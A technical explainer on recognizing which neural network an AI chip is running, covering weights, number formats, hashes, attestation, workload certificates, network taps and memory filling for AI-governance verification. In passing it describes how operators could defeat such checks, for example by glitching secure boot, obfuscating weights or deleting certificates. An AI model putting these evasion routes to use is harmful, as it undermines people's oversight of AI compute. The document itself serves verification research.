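# Identifying which neural network a chip is running from its weights or activations

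## What a chip holds when it runs a model, and what counts as the same model

Model identification in hardware means using the numbers in a chip's memory to work out which neural network the chip is running. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that its developers set by training it on data. To run the network, an operator loads the weights into the memory of one or more AI accelerators, which are chips that multiply large arrays of numbers quickly. Anyone who can read that memory could in principle recognize the model, whatever the operator calls it.

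Interest in the problem comes from AI governance. Some researchers have proposed that chips run only models that an authority has approved, or refuse to run models that it has forbidden. Both rules need a test that matches the numbers on a chip to a known model, and the test may have to work even after someone has compressed the model, trained it further or rearranged its parts. How hard that is depends on how the rule defines "the same model".

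### Weights and activations

A network with nine weights is enough to show what a chip stores. It takes two input numbers and passes them to three hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its two input weights and adds the products. If the sum is negative, the neuron replaces it with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds the three products.

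| Neuron | Input weights | Output weight | Result for input (1, 0) | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.52, -0.31) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.2340 |
| 2 | (-0.18, 0.77) | -0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.06) | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.2632 |

For the input (1, 0), the sum in neuron 2 is -0.18, so ReLU turns it into zero, and the output is 0.2340 + 0.2632 = 0.4972. The hidden results (0.52, 0, 0.94) are activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input. The input (0, 1) produces different activations, (0, 0.77, 0.06), and an output of -0.4606, but the nine weights stay the same. An inspector can therefore learn about the network from its weights without knowing the input, but has to know or choose the input to learn about the network from its activations.

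A model's weights stay fixed during inference, when the chip is answering requests, but change at every step of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this difference as one possible way to tell training from inference, though they say it is unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

### Number formats

A chip stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and the format limits which values it can store. For example, none of the common formats can store 0.52 exactly. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits sets the scale, and the remaining fraction bits set the precision.

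| Format | Sign + exponent + fraction bits | Nearest value to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 0.51999998 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 0.52001953 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 0.51953125 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 0.5 |

Developers often publish weights in BF16, and operators often convert them to eight or four bits to save memory. Storing the small network in BF16 changes all nine of its weights and moves the output for (1, 0) from 0.4972 to 0.4963, even if the chip does the arithmetic without further rounding.

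Chips also round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, when every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Chips split long sums differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together, so two chips with identical weights can compute slightly different activations for the same input.

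### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's row is the starting value of its residual stream, a list of numbers that each block updates by adding its output. The length of this list, d, is the model's width.

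Before a block uses the residual stream x, it rescales it. The usual method today is RMSNorm (root mean square normalization), which divides each entry by the typical size of all the entries and multiplies it by a learned weight g, the gain:

y_i = g_i × x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If all gains are 1 and we ignore ε, RMSNorm turns the small network's hidden activations (0.52, 0, 0.94) into about (0.84, 0, 1.52).

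The block's attention layer then moves information between tokens. It multiplies y by three weight matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value for each token. To score the current token against itself and each earlier token, it multiplies the matching entries of the current token's query and the other token's key and adds the products. It converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. A layer usually does this in several parallel "heads". Many models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. A fourth matrix, O, maps the heads' combined averages back to width d, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

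The feed-forward layer comes next, after another RMSNorm. It has the same structure as the small network but is larger. One matrix feeds thousands of hidden neurons, each neuron applies a simple non-linear function, and another matrix returns the results to width d so they can be added to the stream. Many current models add a gate matrix, whose output multiplies the hidden activations entry by entry. After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

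The weights are the natural place to look because of their size. A fairly small model with 32 blocks, a width of 4,096, gated feed-forward layers of 11,008 neurons, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 6.7 billion weights, which fill 13.5 gigabytes in BF16. Two thirds of the weights in each block belong to the feed-forward layer. The residual stream of one token takes only eight kilobytes, and the chip soon overwrites it. The chip keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens until the conversation ends, and these take about half a megabyte per token in this model. Operators split larger models across many chips, so any one chip may hold only a fraction of the weights.

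### Scoring a resemblance

Inspectors who compare weights or activations need a measure of how alike two lists of numbers are. Cosine similarity is the most common one. For lists a and b of equal length, it multiplies matching entries, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists taken as arrows in space:

cos(a, b) = (a_1b_1 + … + a_nb_n) / (√(a_1² + … + a_n²) × √(b_1² + … + b_n²))

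The score runs from -1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. The input weights of neurons 1 and 3 in the small network score 0.82, and those of neurons 1 and 2 score -0.69. Doubling every entry of a list does not affect its scores. Two short lists can resemble each other by chance, but this is much less likely with long lists. If the entries are independent random numbers centred on zero, the score for two lists of n entries typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is about 0.0002 for matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Because the measure compares entries position by position, it can miss a close relation between two lists that hold their entries in different orders.

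An inspector sets a threshold and treats any score above it as a match. The test's true positive rate is the share of related models it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of unrelated models it wrongly flags. A test that catches 190 of 200 related models and flags 20 of 1,000 unrelated ones has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold can catch more related models, but it usually flags more unrelated ones too. Calculating either rate requires first deciding which pairs of models count as related.

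### Three meanings of "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two copies are the same model if every stored weight matches bit for bit. An inspector can check this easily by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from the files. Identical weights do not quite guarantee identical behaviour, because the surrounding software also affects what the model does. Scher and Thiergart's version of the check therefore compares both the weights and the code that runs the model between evaluation and deployment.

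People who care about behaviour may instead call two models the same if they give the same outputs, which models with different weights can do. If an engineer doubles both input weights of neuron 1 in the small network and halves its output weight, the output stays the same for every possible input. For a large model, this kind of sameness is hard to prove by testing. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 different prompts of ten tokens each, so a tester can only try a sample. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running an evaluation on a deployed model to see whether the results match the original ones. The results only need to be close enough to count as a match, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the method would work against a developer who was trying to defeat it.

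A third meaning of "the same model" is descent. One model descends from another if somebody made it by altering the other's weights, however much its behaviour has changed since. The original, trained from scratch, is the base model, and the altered versions are its derivatives. An inspector who has only the weights must infer this history from traces in them. Paper records may not help. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees judge such derivatives far harder to trace than equipment.

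The meanings agree about an untouched copy and disagree about almost everything else:

| What someone did to the original | Same bits? | Same outputs? | Descended from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the file | Yes | Yes, apart from rounding in the arithmetic | Yes |
| Doubled a neuron's input weights and halved its output weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored the weights in fewer bits | No | Nearly | Yes |
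| Trained the model further on new data | No | No | Yes |
| Trained a new network from scratch on the original's answers | No | Partly | No |

The last row describes distillation, which matters in policy because the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee attribute much of Chinese developers' apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. A distilled model may produce outputs similar to its source's, but its weights have a separate origin, so a test for altered copies would find no shared weights.

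### Permitting models and forbidding them

A licence check lets a chip run a model only if the model is on an approved list. "Same bits" suits this check well, because an authority approves a model after examining one particular set of weights, and its conclusions may not hold if those weights change. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, once a model's weights are public, a user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A licence check based on descent would accept the altered version because it derives from the approved one. A "same bits" check would reject it, but would also reject harmless conversions, so an operator who wants to store an approved model in four bits would have to get the four-bit version approved too.

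If a chip refuses only the exact files on a banned list, changing a single weight takes a model off the list, and the authority would have to collect every derivative that anyone ever makes. A lasting ban therefore has to cover derivatives, which requires a way to test whether one model descends from another. The United States now has a ban roughly like this. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and third-party products developed using DeepSeek, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The order does not cover private firms, and in mid-November the administration was considering whether to make them disclose their use of Chinese models instead of imposing new restrictions, as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese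 AI use* (2026) reported. The phrase "developed using" is broader than descent, since it could also cover a product that only sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, or a new model trained on the answers. Comparing weights would not settle those cases.

The harm from a false positive also depends on the rule being enforced. Under a ban, it stops a business from running an unrelated, lawful model, while under a licence check it lets an unexamined model run. If a specification gives one acceptable error rate for "model recognition" without naming the rule, readers can't tell what harm the errors would cause.

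When an operator has declared a model, a customer or inspector wants to check whether the chip is computing that model's answers. "Same outputs" is close to the standard they need, although it fits neither rule very well.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers an international halt to some kinds of AI research, under which chips should not run models able to do that research. He argues that a list of approved models is safer than a list of banned ones, because evaluators cannot reliably rule out that a model has a given ability. He also mentions a limit on model size, which would require only a count of the weights.

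### Proposals for chips that recognize models

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey gives the fullest treatment of the idea. They imagine nearly all AI chips carrying a secure, tamper-resistant add-on processor that can monitor and limit what the chip does. An international authority could then restrict chips to running or training models it had approved. They estimate that designing and putting in place such restrictions would take two to six years, but they stress that they have low confidence in their estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They think the scheme may be feasible, though very difficult, if running a model takes a lot of computing power, for example more than 64 of the most advanced AI chips. If the model can run on consumer hardware, they think an authority probably couldn't bring all such hardware under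 its control.

In a narrower version from the same survey, the authority certifies whole operations, such as answering requests with Meta's Llama 70B model on one specific type of Nvidia server, and issues the exact code for each. This is close to a same-bits rule for software, and Scher and Thiergart estimate it would take two to five years.

Two proposals from online forums in 2026 have a simpler aim. One is modeled on the certificates that websites use to show that they encrypt traffic: a graphics processor would refuse to load a model that lacked a certificate from a compliance authority. Nobody yet knows how to establish conclusively that a model is safe, so the certificate would instead confirm that the weights are exactly as the original developer released them, which makes this a same-bits check. It would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless fine-tuned models,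 and the suggested remedy is to apply the requirement only to the most powerful models.

The other proposal, by a writer who publishes as andrekramermsc, would have chips compute a checksum of a model's weights before running them. Chips would refuse to run or train any model unless its weights, or later changes to them, were openly published. Continued training would need the agreement of several parties, such as three. Because every change would be published, an inspector could look up a model's ancestry instead of inferring it. Readers objected to the danger of making powerful weights public and asked how anyone would enforce the rule on all hardware. The writer conceded that the proposal was a huge undertaking and suggested starting with a check that the model on a chip is the one its developer published.

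Policy papers also use the word "licence" for a mechanism that limits how much a chip computes without identifying the model it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip counts its operations and, once it has used that amount, shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key.

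Chips that recognize models are still only proposals. Scher lists chip-use verification among the mechanisms that still need significant research and development. He thinks it is particularly hard to get chips to attest to a model's identity, meaning to issue a signed statement of what they have loaded, when the hardware and software are proprietary. The closest precedent he finds is digital rights management, the cryptographic locks that media companies put on films and software, and he notes that its track record is poor.

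## Getting a reading of the weights that can be trusted

To recognize a model, an inspector must find its weights in the chip's memory and then confirm that the chip is computing with them. The first step is hard because a chip stores weights as unlabelled blocks of numbers, and the second because the operator under inspection usually controls the computer that would do the reading.

### Unlabelled blocks of memory

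The files that a developer publishes give every array of weights a name and a shape, such as "block 12, gate matrix, 4,096 by 11,008". Those labels stay on the host, the ordinary computer that manages the accelerators. The accelerator receives blocks of bytes to store at given addresses, and then kernels, which are small programs that multiply the numbers at one address by the numbers at another and write the result somewhere else. In BF16, the gate matrix is a block of about 90 megabytes. An engineering simulation could fill a block of the same size and use the same kernel to multiply it.

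Splitting a model across chips makes this worse. With eight chips, an operator may cut each large matrix into eight strips, so that each chip holds only a 4,096 by 1,376 strip of every gate matrix. Serving software may also join the Q, K and V matrices into one array, or store the entries in an order that suits the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that any one accelerator may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplications, and conclude that an inspector also has to know how data moves between the chips.

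Investigators can recover a model from memory if the host's records are intact. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) built a forensic tool for memory images, which are complete copies of a machine's memory at one moment. According to their slides, the tool searches the memory of the host's Python program for the object that represents the model and collects the names and shapes of its layers. That object does not lead directly to the weights, so the tool then searches for arrays that fit the names and shapes. It recovered 30 models from main memory and GPU memory with 100% accuracy, and the researchers got them running again in a new process. The models were built with two standard software libraries and trained on datasets of small pictures, road signs and film reviews, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would work on a large language model split across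 a cluster. An operator who controls the host could also alter the records that the tool starts from.

### Where a check could sit

Designers have several places to put a check. Each gives a different view of the model and requires the inspector to trust different people.

| Place | What a check there can read | Whom the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and other host software | Model files, code, and everything the host sends to the chip | The operator, who can replace the software |
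| Chip firmware under secure boot | Potentially all of the chip's memory and instructions | The manufacturer, which designs the chip and signs the firmware |
| Confidential computing | Whatever the protected software on the host and chip can read | The makers of the CPU and GPU, and the author of the protected software |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and perhaps its memory | The makers of that processor and of the sealed case around it |
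| Network tap | Traffic on one link, unless the operator has encrypted it | The makers of the tap, and whoever ensures there are no untapped links |
| Memory dump | Everything in memory at one moment | Whoever controls the hardware or software that makes the copy |

The driver is the host software that passes memory blocks and kernels to the accelerator. A check there is easy to write because the labels are readily available, but the operator can remove it just as easily. It therefore does little against an operator who wants to run a forbidden model, though it suits a customer who trusts the cloud provider and wants to catch honest mistakes.

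Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's own components. Under secure boot, a chip refuses to start firmware that lacks a valid signature, normally the manufacturer's. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. A firmware check could therefore read weights anywhere in the GPU. However, only the manufacturer can install such a check, and outside auditors would find it hard to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip. Secure boot is also vulnerable to a well-known physical attack, in which briefly disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check can make a chip without the right protections accept unsigned firmware.

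Confidential computing protects a program and its data from the owner of the machine. The hardware sets up a trusted execution environment, a region that the host's operating system cannot read or alter. It attests to the software it loaded at launch, so a remote customer can check it before sending data. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this as moving the root of trust from the cloud provider's software to the hardware vendor.

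Model identification depends on what the attestation covers. In *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large generative models, the GPU attests to its own configuration, such as its boot code, its firmware and whether confidential mode is on. This doesn't show which weights the GPU later received. To identify the model, the inspector also needs the hardware to attest to a piece of software that reads the weights and attests to them in turn. Petrie and Aarne describe a design of this kind from the company EQTY Lab. Security keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software on the device at the start, along with a session key, which then signs any data or code that arrives later.

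The chain can be trusted only if the hardware beneath it can. *PAL\*M* assumes that the CPU and GPU work correctly and leaves physical attacks out of scope, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but not for an inspector whose suspect has physical access to the hardware. Newer chips protect more of the system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 in confidential mode leaves both its main memory and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unprotected, and that the next generation adds encryption for both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes that newer generation as protecting weights and activations in GPU memory and on every link. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre hardware and is not available to an ordinary tenant using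 a consumer card.

Inspection also conflicts with the purpose of confidential computing, which customers buy to keep outsiders, including inspectors, away from their weights. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's implementation stops other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, although Nvidia otherwise supports such access. Unless Nvidia changes that, an inspector must either read from inside the protected region or ask the operator to switch the protection off.

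### Workload certificates

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how chips could vouch for the models they run. Their "workload certificate" is a signed record of how a cluster produced its results, stating for example that a specific model wrote a text in response to specific inputs. The scheme needs secure boot on the cluster's AI chips and CPUs, and nobody should be able to disable it without leaving evidence. It also needs a private signing key that the operator can neither read nor overwrite. Secure boot then ensures that approved system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, is running. The process goes as follows:

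1. The operator declares the workload while loading it. The declaration uses a fixed format and says whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. The system software tests the declaration by analysing the code, the data in the chips during the run, or both.
3. It checks whether the model has the properties that the rule requires. Baker and colleagues have safety evaluations in mind, but a licence check could hash the declared weights and look for the result on an approved list.
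4. The chip signs a certificate with its private key.
5. The inspector collects the certificates and checks that none are missing.

The main difficulty is testing the declaration, because an operator could point to a block of memory that holds an approved model while running a different one stored elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at how the code is organized and how data moves. During training, for instance, weights take part in all-reduce operations, in which chips combine their results. During inference, the 13.5-gigabyte example model has to read nearly all of its weights to produce each token. If the kernels rarely read the declared block but repeatedly read another of similar size, the declaration is probably false.

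Baker and colleagues argue that the analysis has to cover what happens inside the cluster, although it would be simpler to watch only what enters and leaves. An operator could encode the weights of a forbidden model in output that looks harmless, and a cluster can generate its own training data internally.

The inspector doesn't have to rely on the system software for the whole analysis. The tests can run under confidential computing, which hides their details from the operator, with the answer limited to a few bits so that it can't leak the model. Alternatively, the system software can sign a log of the data, which the inspector tests later on a separate cluster that both sides have secured. This lets the inspector apply better tests to old records, but the records have to be stored.

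An operator could hide a forbidden run by deleting its certificate. To make deletions detectable, a chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. The inspector could also check whether the certificates account for all the computing time. If 100 chips ran for 720 hours and the certificates cover 60,000 chip-hours, the operator must explain the other 12,000. Baker and colleagues also consider a cluster in which the operator mixes ordinary chips with compliant ones, so that some of the work goes unrecorded. They propose that compliant chips require proof that their neighbours are running the same protocol.

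Only a limited open-source version of workload certificates exists. Baker and colleagues warn that operators may obfuscate weights and data, which would make them hard to identify. They list this as an open research problem even for trustworthy system software with access to memory and kernels. Methods for protecting model owners, such as Mao, Zhao and colleagues' *Amulet* (2025), already let accelerators compute on disguised weights, so a reading of GPU memory may not show recognizable weights.

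Under a licence check, the authority can put the burden of identification on the operator by refusing any workload whose weights it cannot identify. A ban puts no such burden on the operator, because the chip refuses only the networks it recognizes and runs everything else.

### Whether the hardware would hold

Every mechanism built into the chip, including certificates, fails if the operator can defeat secure boot or extract the signing key. Baker and colleagues tabulate six reasons to doubt these mechanisms.

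Leading companies' security features have a mixed track record at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got around them. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Secure boot on iPhones shows signs of improvement. Owners could once bypass it easily, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

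The way chips are designed is also a worry. Makers of high-performance chips rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products before release. Leading AI chips also lack a hardware security module, a part of the chip that handles only security and is therefore easier to protect. Commercial pressure discourages chipmakers from fixing these problems, since stronger security can slow a chip or delay its launch.

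An inspector may also distrust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. The operator keeps the chip in its own building, so it has plenty of time to attack it. A manufacturer can patch some firmware but not flawed circuits, so chips with flawed circuits would have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

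Baker and colleagues propose countermeasures. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare the circuits with the published design. The approved system software could be small, since some open-source hypervisors, which isolate programs running on the same machine, have tens of thousands of lines of code, while Linux has millions. Without a major effort of this kind, they expect built-in checks to have irreparable flaws that operators can exploit, though they acknowledge that existing checks might be secure enough.

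How much security is enough depends on the adversary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute resistance to it. That standard works when an inspector can visit and impose consequences, but not when a chip is supposed to refuse a banned model on its own, because the model could run for months before anyone found the tampering.

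### Devices beside the chip

The alternative is to leave the AI chip untrusted and put the check on separate hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and everything it connects to, with both inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could read all data and instructions going to and from the chip, and some of the chip's internal state. It would be much simpler than the AI chip, so its makers could publish the design for rival governments to examine.

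Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to build the processor. A device in a spare expansion slot could read the GPU's memory, but the data would pass through other components, where a skilled operator might falsify it. Placing the processor on the main data path makes falsification harder, because the chip has no other source of data and instructions. They favour replacing the network card, which already sits on such a path and which a third party could swap without redesigning the GPU. Building the processor into the accelerator would give the best security and access, but they estimate that chips with the feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier development.

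The design's effect on performance and the security of its sealed case are both uncertain. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if another processor mediated all its traffic. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they find it hard to say what each additional device would cost to break.

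A network tap is a more modest device that copies the data passing along a link. Baker and colleagues consider placing taps either at individual chips or at the level of servers and above. A chip-level tap would have to intercept the chip's connections to memory or to other chips, which carry terabytes per second. Fitting one would mean redesigning proprietary, cutting-edge parts, some of which manufacturers package together with the chip. Links at the server level and above carry around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open specifications, so they are easier to tap, but a tap there misses everything that stays inside the server. Even at that rate, recording all the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to sample at random or process the data as it passes.

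A tap that records at random moments could easily miss the weights. At 100 gigabytes per second, the example model's 13.5 gigabytes of weights cross the link in about a seventh of a second, and they may not cross it again until the operator restarts the server. After loading, the link carries mostly prompts and answers, or activations if the model spans several servers. A tap at the edge of the data centre would record even less of the weights, and none at all if the operator trained the model inside the data centre.

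Taps at that outer edge are cheap, however. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note updated in April 2026, nacicankaya puts their upfront cost below 0.01% of the data centre's, while taps on internal traffic would probably need to be introduced gradually. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a design in which taps are the default source of evidence. The system commits to its records when it captures them, and an inspector later examines a random sample. Such records mainly support checks that recompute sampled work, which do not rely on capturing the weights in transit.

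If the chips encrypt their traffic, as they do under confidential computing, a tap copies only unreadable data unless the operator discloses the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the operator supervises, or leaving confidential computing off in normal operation. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes measuring only the amount and rate of communication. Encryption interferes less with this approach, but traffic volume cannot show which model is running.

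According to Baker and colleagues, verifying from the logs that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared is an unsolved problem, even with unencrypted traffic from every chip.

### Filling the memory

Another approach is to leave no room for a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a tap that can send data as well as copy it could fill most of a cluster's memory with random data or the weights of a known model. The inspector would then ask for the data back. If the cluster returns it correctly and has nowhere else to store it, most of its memory cannot be holding anything else. The inspector doesn't need to search for hidden weights or recognize a disguised copy.

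The idea has a precedent on much smaller machines. In a memory-erasure protocol, an inspector instructs a device to overwrite its memory and send back proof that no malicious software remains. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran the first experimental comparison of such protocols for cheap internet-connected devices. They found that existing protocols are feasible, although slow devices may take several seconds, and that none performed best in every setting.

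An AI cluster is harder to test because its chips can reach so much other storage. An operator could keep the filler, the data meant to occupy a chip's memory, on another server and fetch pieces of it when the inspector asks for them. The inspector would have to disconnect the cluster during the test or time the answers closely enough to tell local memory from remote memory. Random data is the safer filler because nobody can compress it to free up space, but known weights let the chip keep doing useful work during the test.

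The memory of a chip that is answering requests can never be completely full, because the chip needs space for the keys and values of its current conversations. In the example model, twenty conversations of 2,000 tokens each need about 20 gigabytes, and a second model of the same size would easily fit in that space. Memory filling can therefore exclude only models larger than the working space that the inspector agrees to leave free. It is better suited to ruling out the training of large models, because ordinary training must store a gradient for each weight, and usually further numbers for the optimizer, in addition to the weights.

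## Matching exact copies with a cryptographic hash

The simplest way to recognize a model is to check whether its weights exactly match those of a known one. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the weights requires storing only 32 bytes per known model, whereas comparing the weights directly would require a full reference copy beside every chip.

### What a match proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that make a hash function secure. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash.

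A licence check depends mainly on collision resistance. Without it, a developer could prepare two models with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval and run the other. Preimage resistance lets a developer publish the hash of a private model without revealing its weights.

An unrelated model has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of matching a given SHA-256 value, so the false positive rate is effectively zero even when it is checked against a list of a million approved models.

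### Checking a model block by block

SHA-256 works through a file from start to end, and each step needs the result of the one before. A chip therefore learns whether the file is correct only at the last byte, and several chips cannot share the work. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, solves both problems. The software cuts the model into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. For four blocks:

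h_12 = H(h_1, h_2), h_34 = H(h_3, h_4), root = H(h_12, h_34)

To check block 3, a chip needs only the block, h_4, h_12 and the trusted root. It hashes the block, combines the result with h_4 and then with h_12, and compares the outcome with the root. The 13.5-gigabyte example model has about 3.3 million blocks of four kilobytes. Checking one block requires 22 neighbouring hashes, which total 704 bytes.

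Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models under confidential computing, uses such a tree in its commercial service:

1. Its tool, Modelwrap, downloads a specific version of a model, packs the files into a read-only disk image and computes the root.
2. The server passes the root to the Linux kernel as a start-up option. The hardware measures those options, so its attestation covers the root before any weights have loaded.
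3. When the serving software reads a block from the disk, a part of the kernel called dm-verity checks the block against the root. If they disagree, the software gets a read error instead of data.

Each node in Tinfoil's tree joins 128 hashes instead of two, and the tree adds about 0.8% to storage. Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with the check. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the check adds no overhead but no longer protects them, so the guarantee then depends on confidential computing. Anyone can rebuild the root of a public model and compare it with the attested one. With a private model, customers can confirm only that they are getting the same model each time.

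A tree also makes spot checks possible. If someone has altered 1% of the blocks, a random sample of 459 blocks has a 99% chance of including an altered one, and the inspector reads less than two megabytes. Such a sample would almost always miss a change to a single weight.

### Which bytes to hash

Two inspectors get the same hash only if they hash the same bytes in the same order, so a specification has to define both.

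A verifier can hash either the model file or the arrays in memory. File hashes are easy to compute, but an operator could swap the file after the check. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, raise this objection to tools that hash a model on the CPU and then move it to a GPU. Hashing the arrays in GPU memory is closer to checking what the chip runs, but the serving software may already have rearranged them, which would change the hash.

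Gan and Ghodsi's tool hashes arrays that are already in GPU memory. The PyTorch library stores each layer's array in one piece but scatters the layers across memory, so the tool offers three methods. It can copy all the arrays into one block and hash that, hash each layer separately and combine the results, or hash the scattered arrays in place using a table of their addresses. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, copying takes 8.6 gigabytes of extra memory, while each of the other methods takes 54 megabytes. The methods divide the arrays or combine the hashes differently, so they will generally give different root hashes for the same weights. A specification therefore needs to include the method as well as the hash function, such as SHA-256.

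The number format matters even when conversion loses nothing. BF16, FP16 and FP32 can all store 0.51953125 exactly, but as different bytes:

| Format | Bytes, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 3F 05 |
| FP16 | 38 28 |
| FP32 | 3F 05 00 00 |

Reordering or splitting the weights also changes the hash. Joining the Q, K and V matrices, or cutting each matrix into strips for eight chips, changes the sequence of bytes without changing any weight. An authority could define a standard form, with arrays sorted by name and written row by row in the published format. The checking software would then convert the operator's weights to this form before hashing, which would reverse any joining or splitting but could not recover digits lost to rounding.

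Whoever writes the specification also has to decide whether the hash covers code and settings. An operator who changes the constant in RMSNorm or the rules for splitting text into tokens changes the model's answers without changing the weights. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the software applies on top of a base model, are a bigger gap because a hash of the base model alone would miss them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers them by hashing the base model and its adapter together. A separate signature ties each answer to the model, the input and the fixed instructions the model received.

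If one hash covers the settings and code as well as the weights, a routine software update changes the hash and requires new approval. Separate hashes for each would let an authority renew one approval without reopening the others.

### Ascend-CC: checking weights and code on the accelerator

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) moved the check onto the accelerator so that nobody has to trust the host. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre AI chip. Their protocol involves the model's owner, a customer with private data, and a cloud company that neither trusts.

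1. The owner and the customer each agree on a secret key with the chip. The chip proves its identity with a key built in at the factory and a measurement of its firmware.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the kernels and attaches message authentication codes. Such a code is a short check value, here 16 bytes, that only someone with the secret key can compute. Another code covers the order of the kernels, and the owner sends it to the customer.
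3. The host copies the encrypted model to the chip and queues a list of tasks, each of which points to the memory address of a kernel. It sends the addresses to the customer, who returns codes for both the addresses and the kernel order.
4. When the host gives the command to run, the chip first cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue.
5. The chip recomputes the code for the queued addresses and stops if it is wrong. It then decrypts the kernels and checks each one and their order.
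6. If everything matches, the chip decrypts the weights in place and runs the model.

A host could leave the weights unchanged but point a task at a different kernel. A hash of the weights would miss this attack, which steps 3 and 5 address.

The protocol made setup take 50 to 71% longer for a model with 125 million weights, but Dhar and colleagues could not measure any difference for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion. It generally slowed the Llama models' answers to requests by less than 0.1%. All of these models fit on one chip, so the results don't show how the protocol would work for a model split across many chips.

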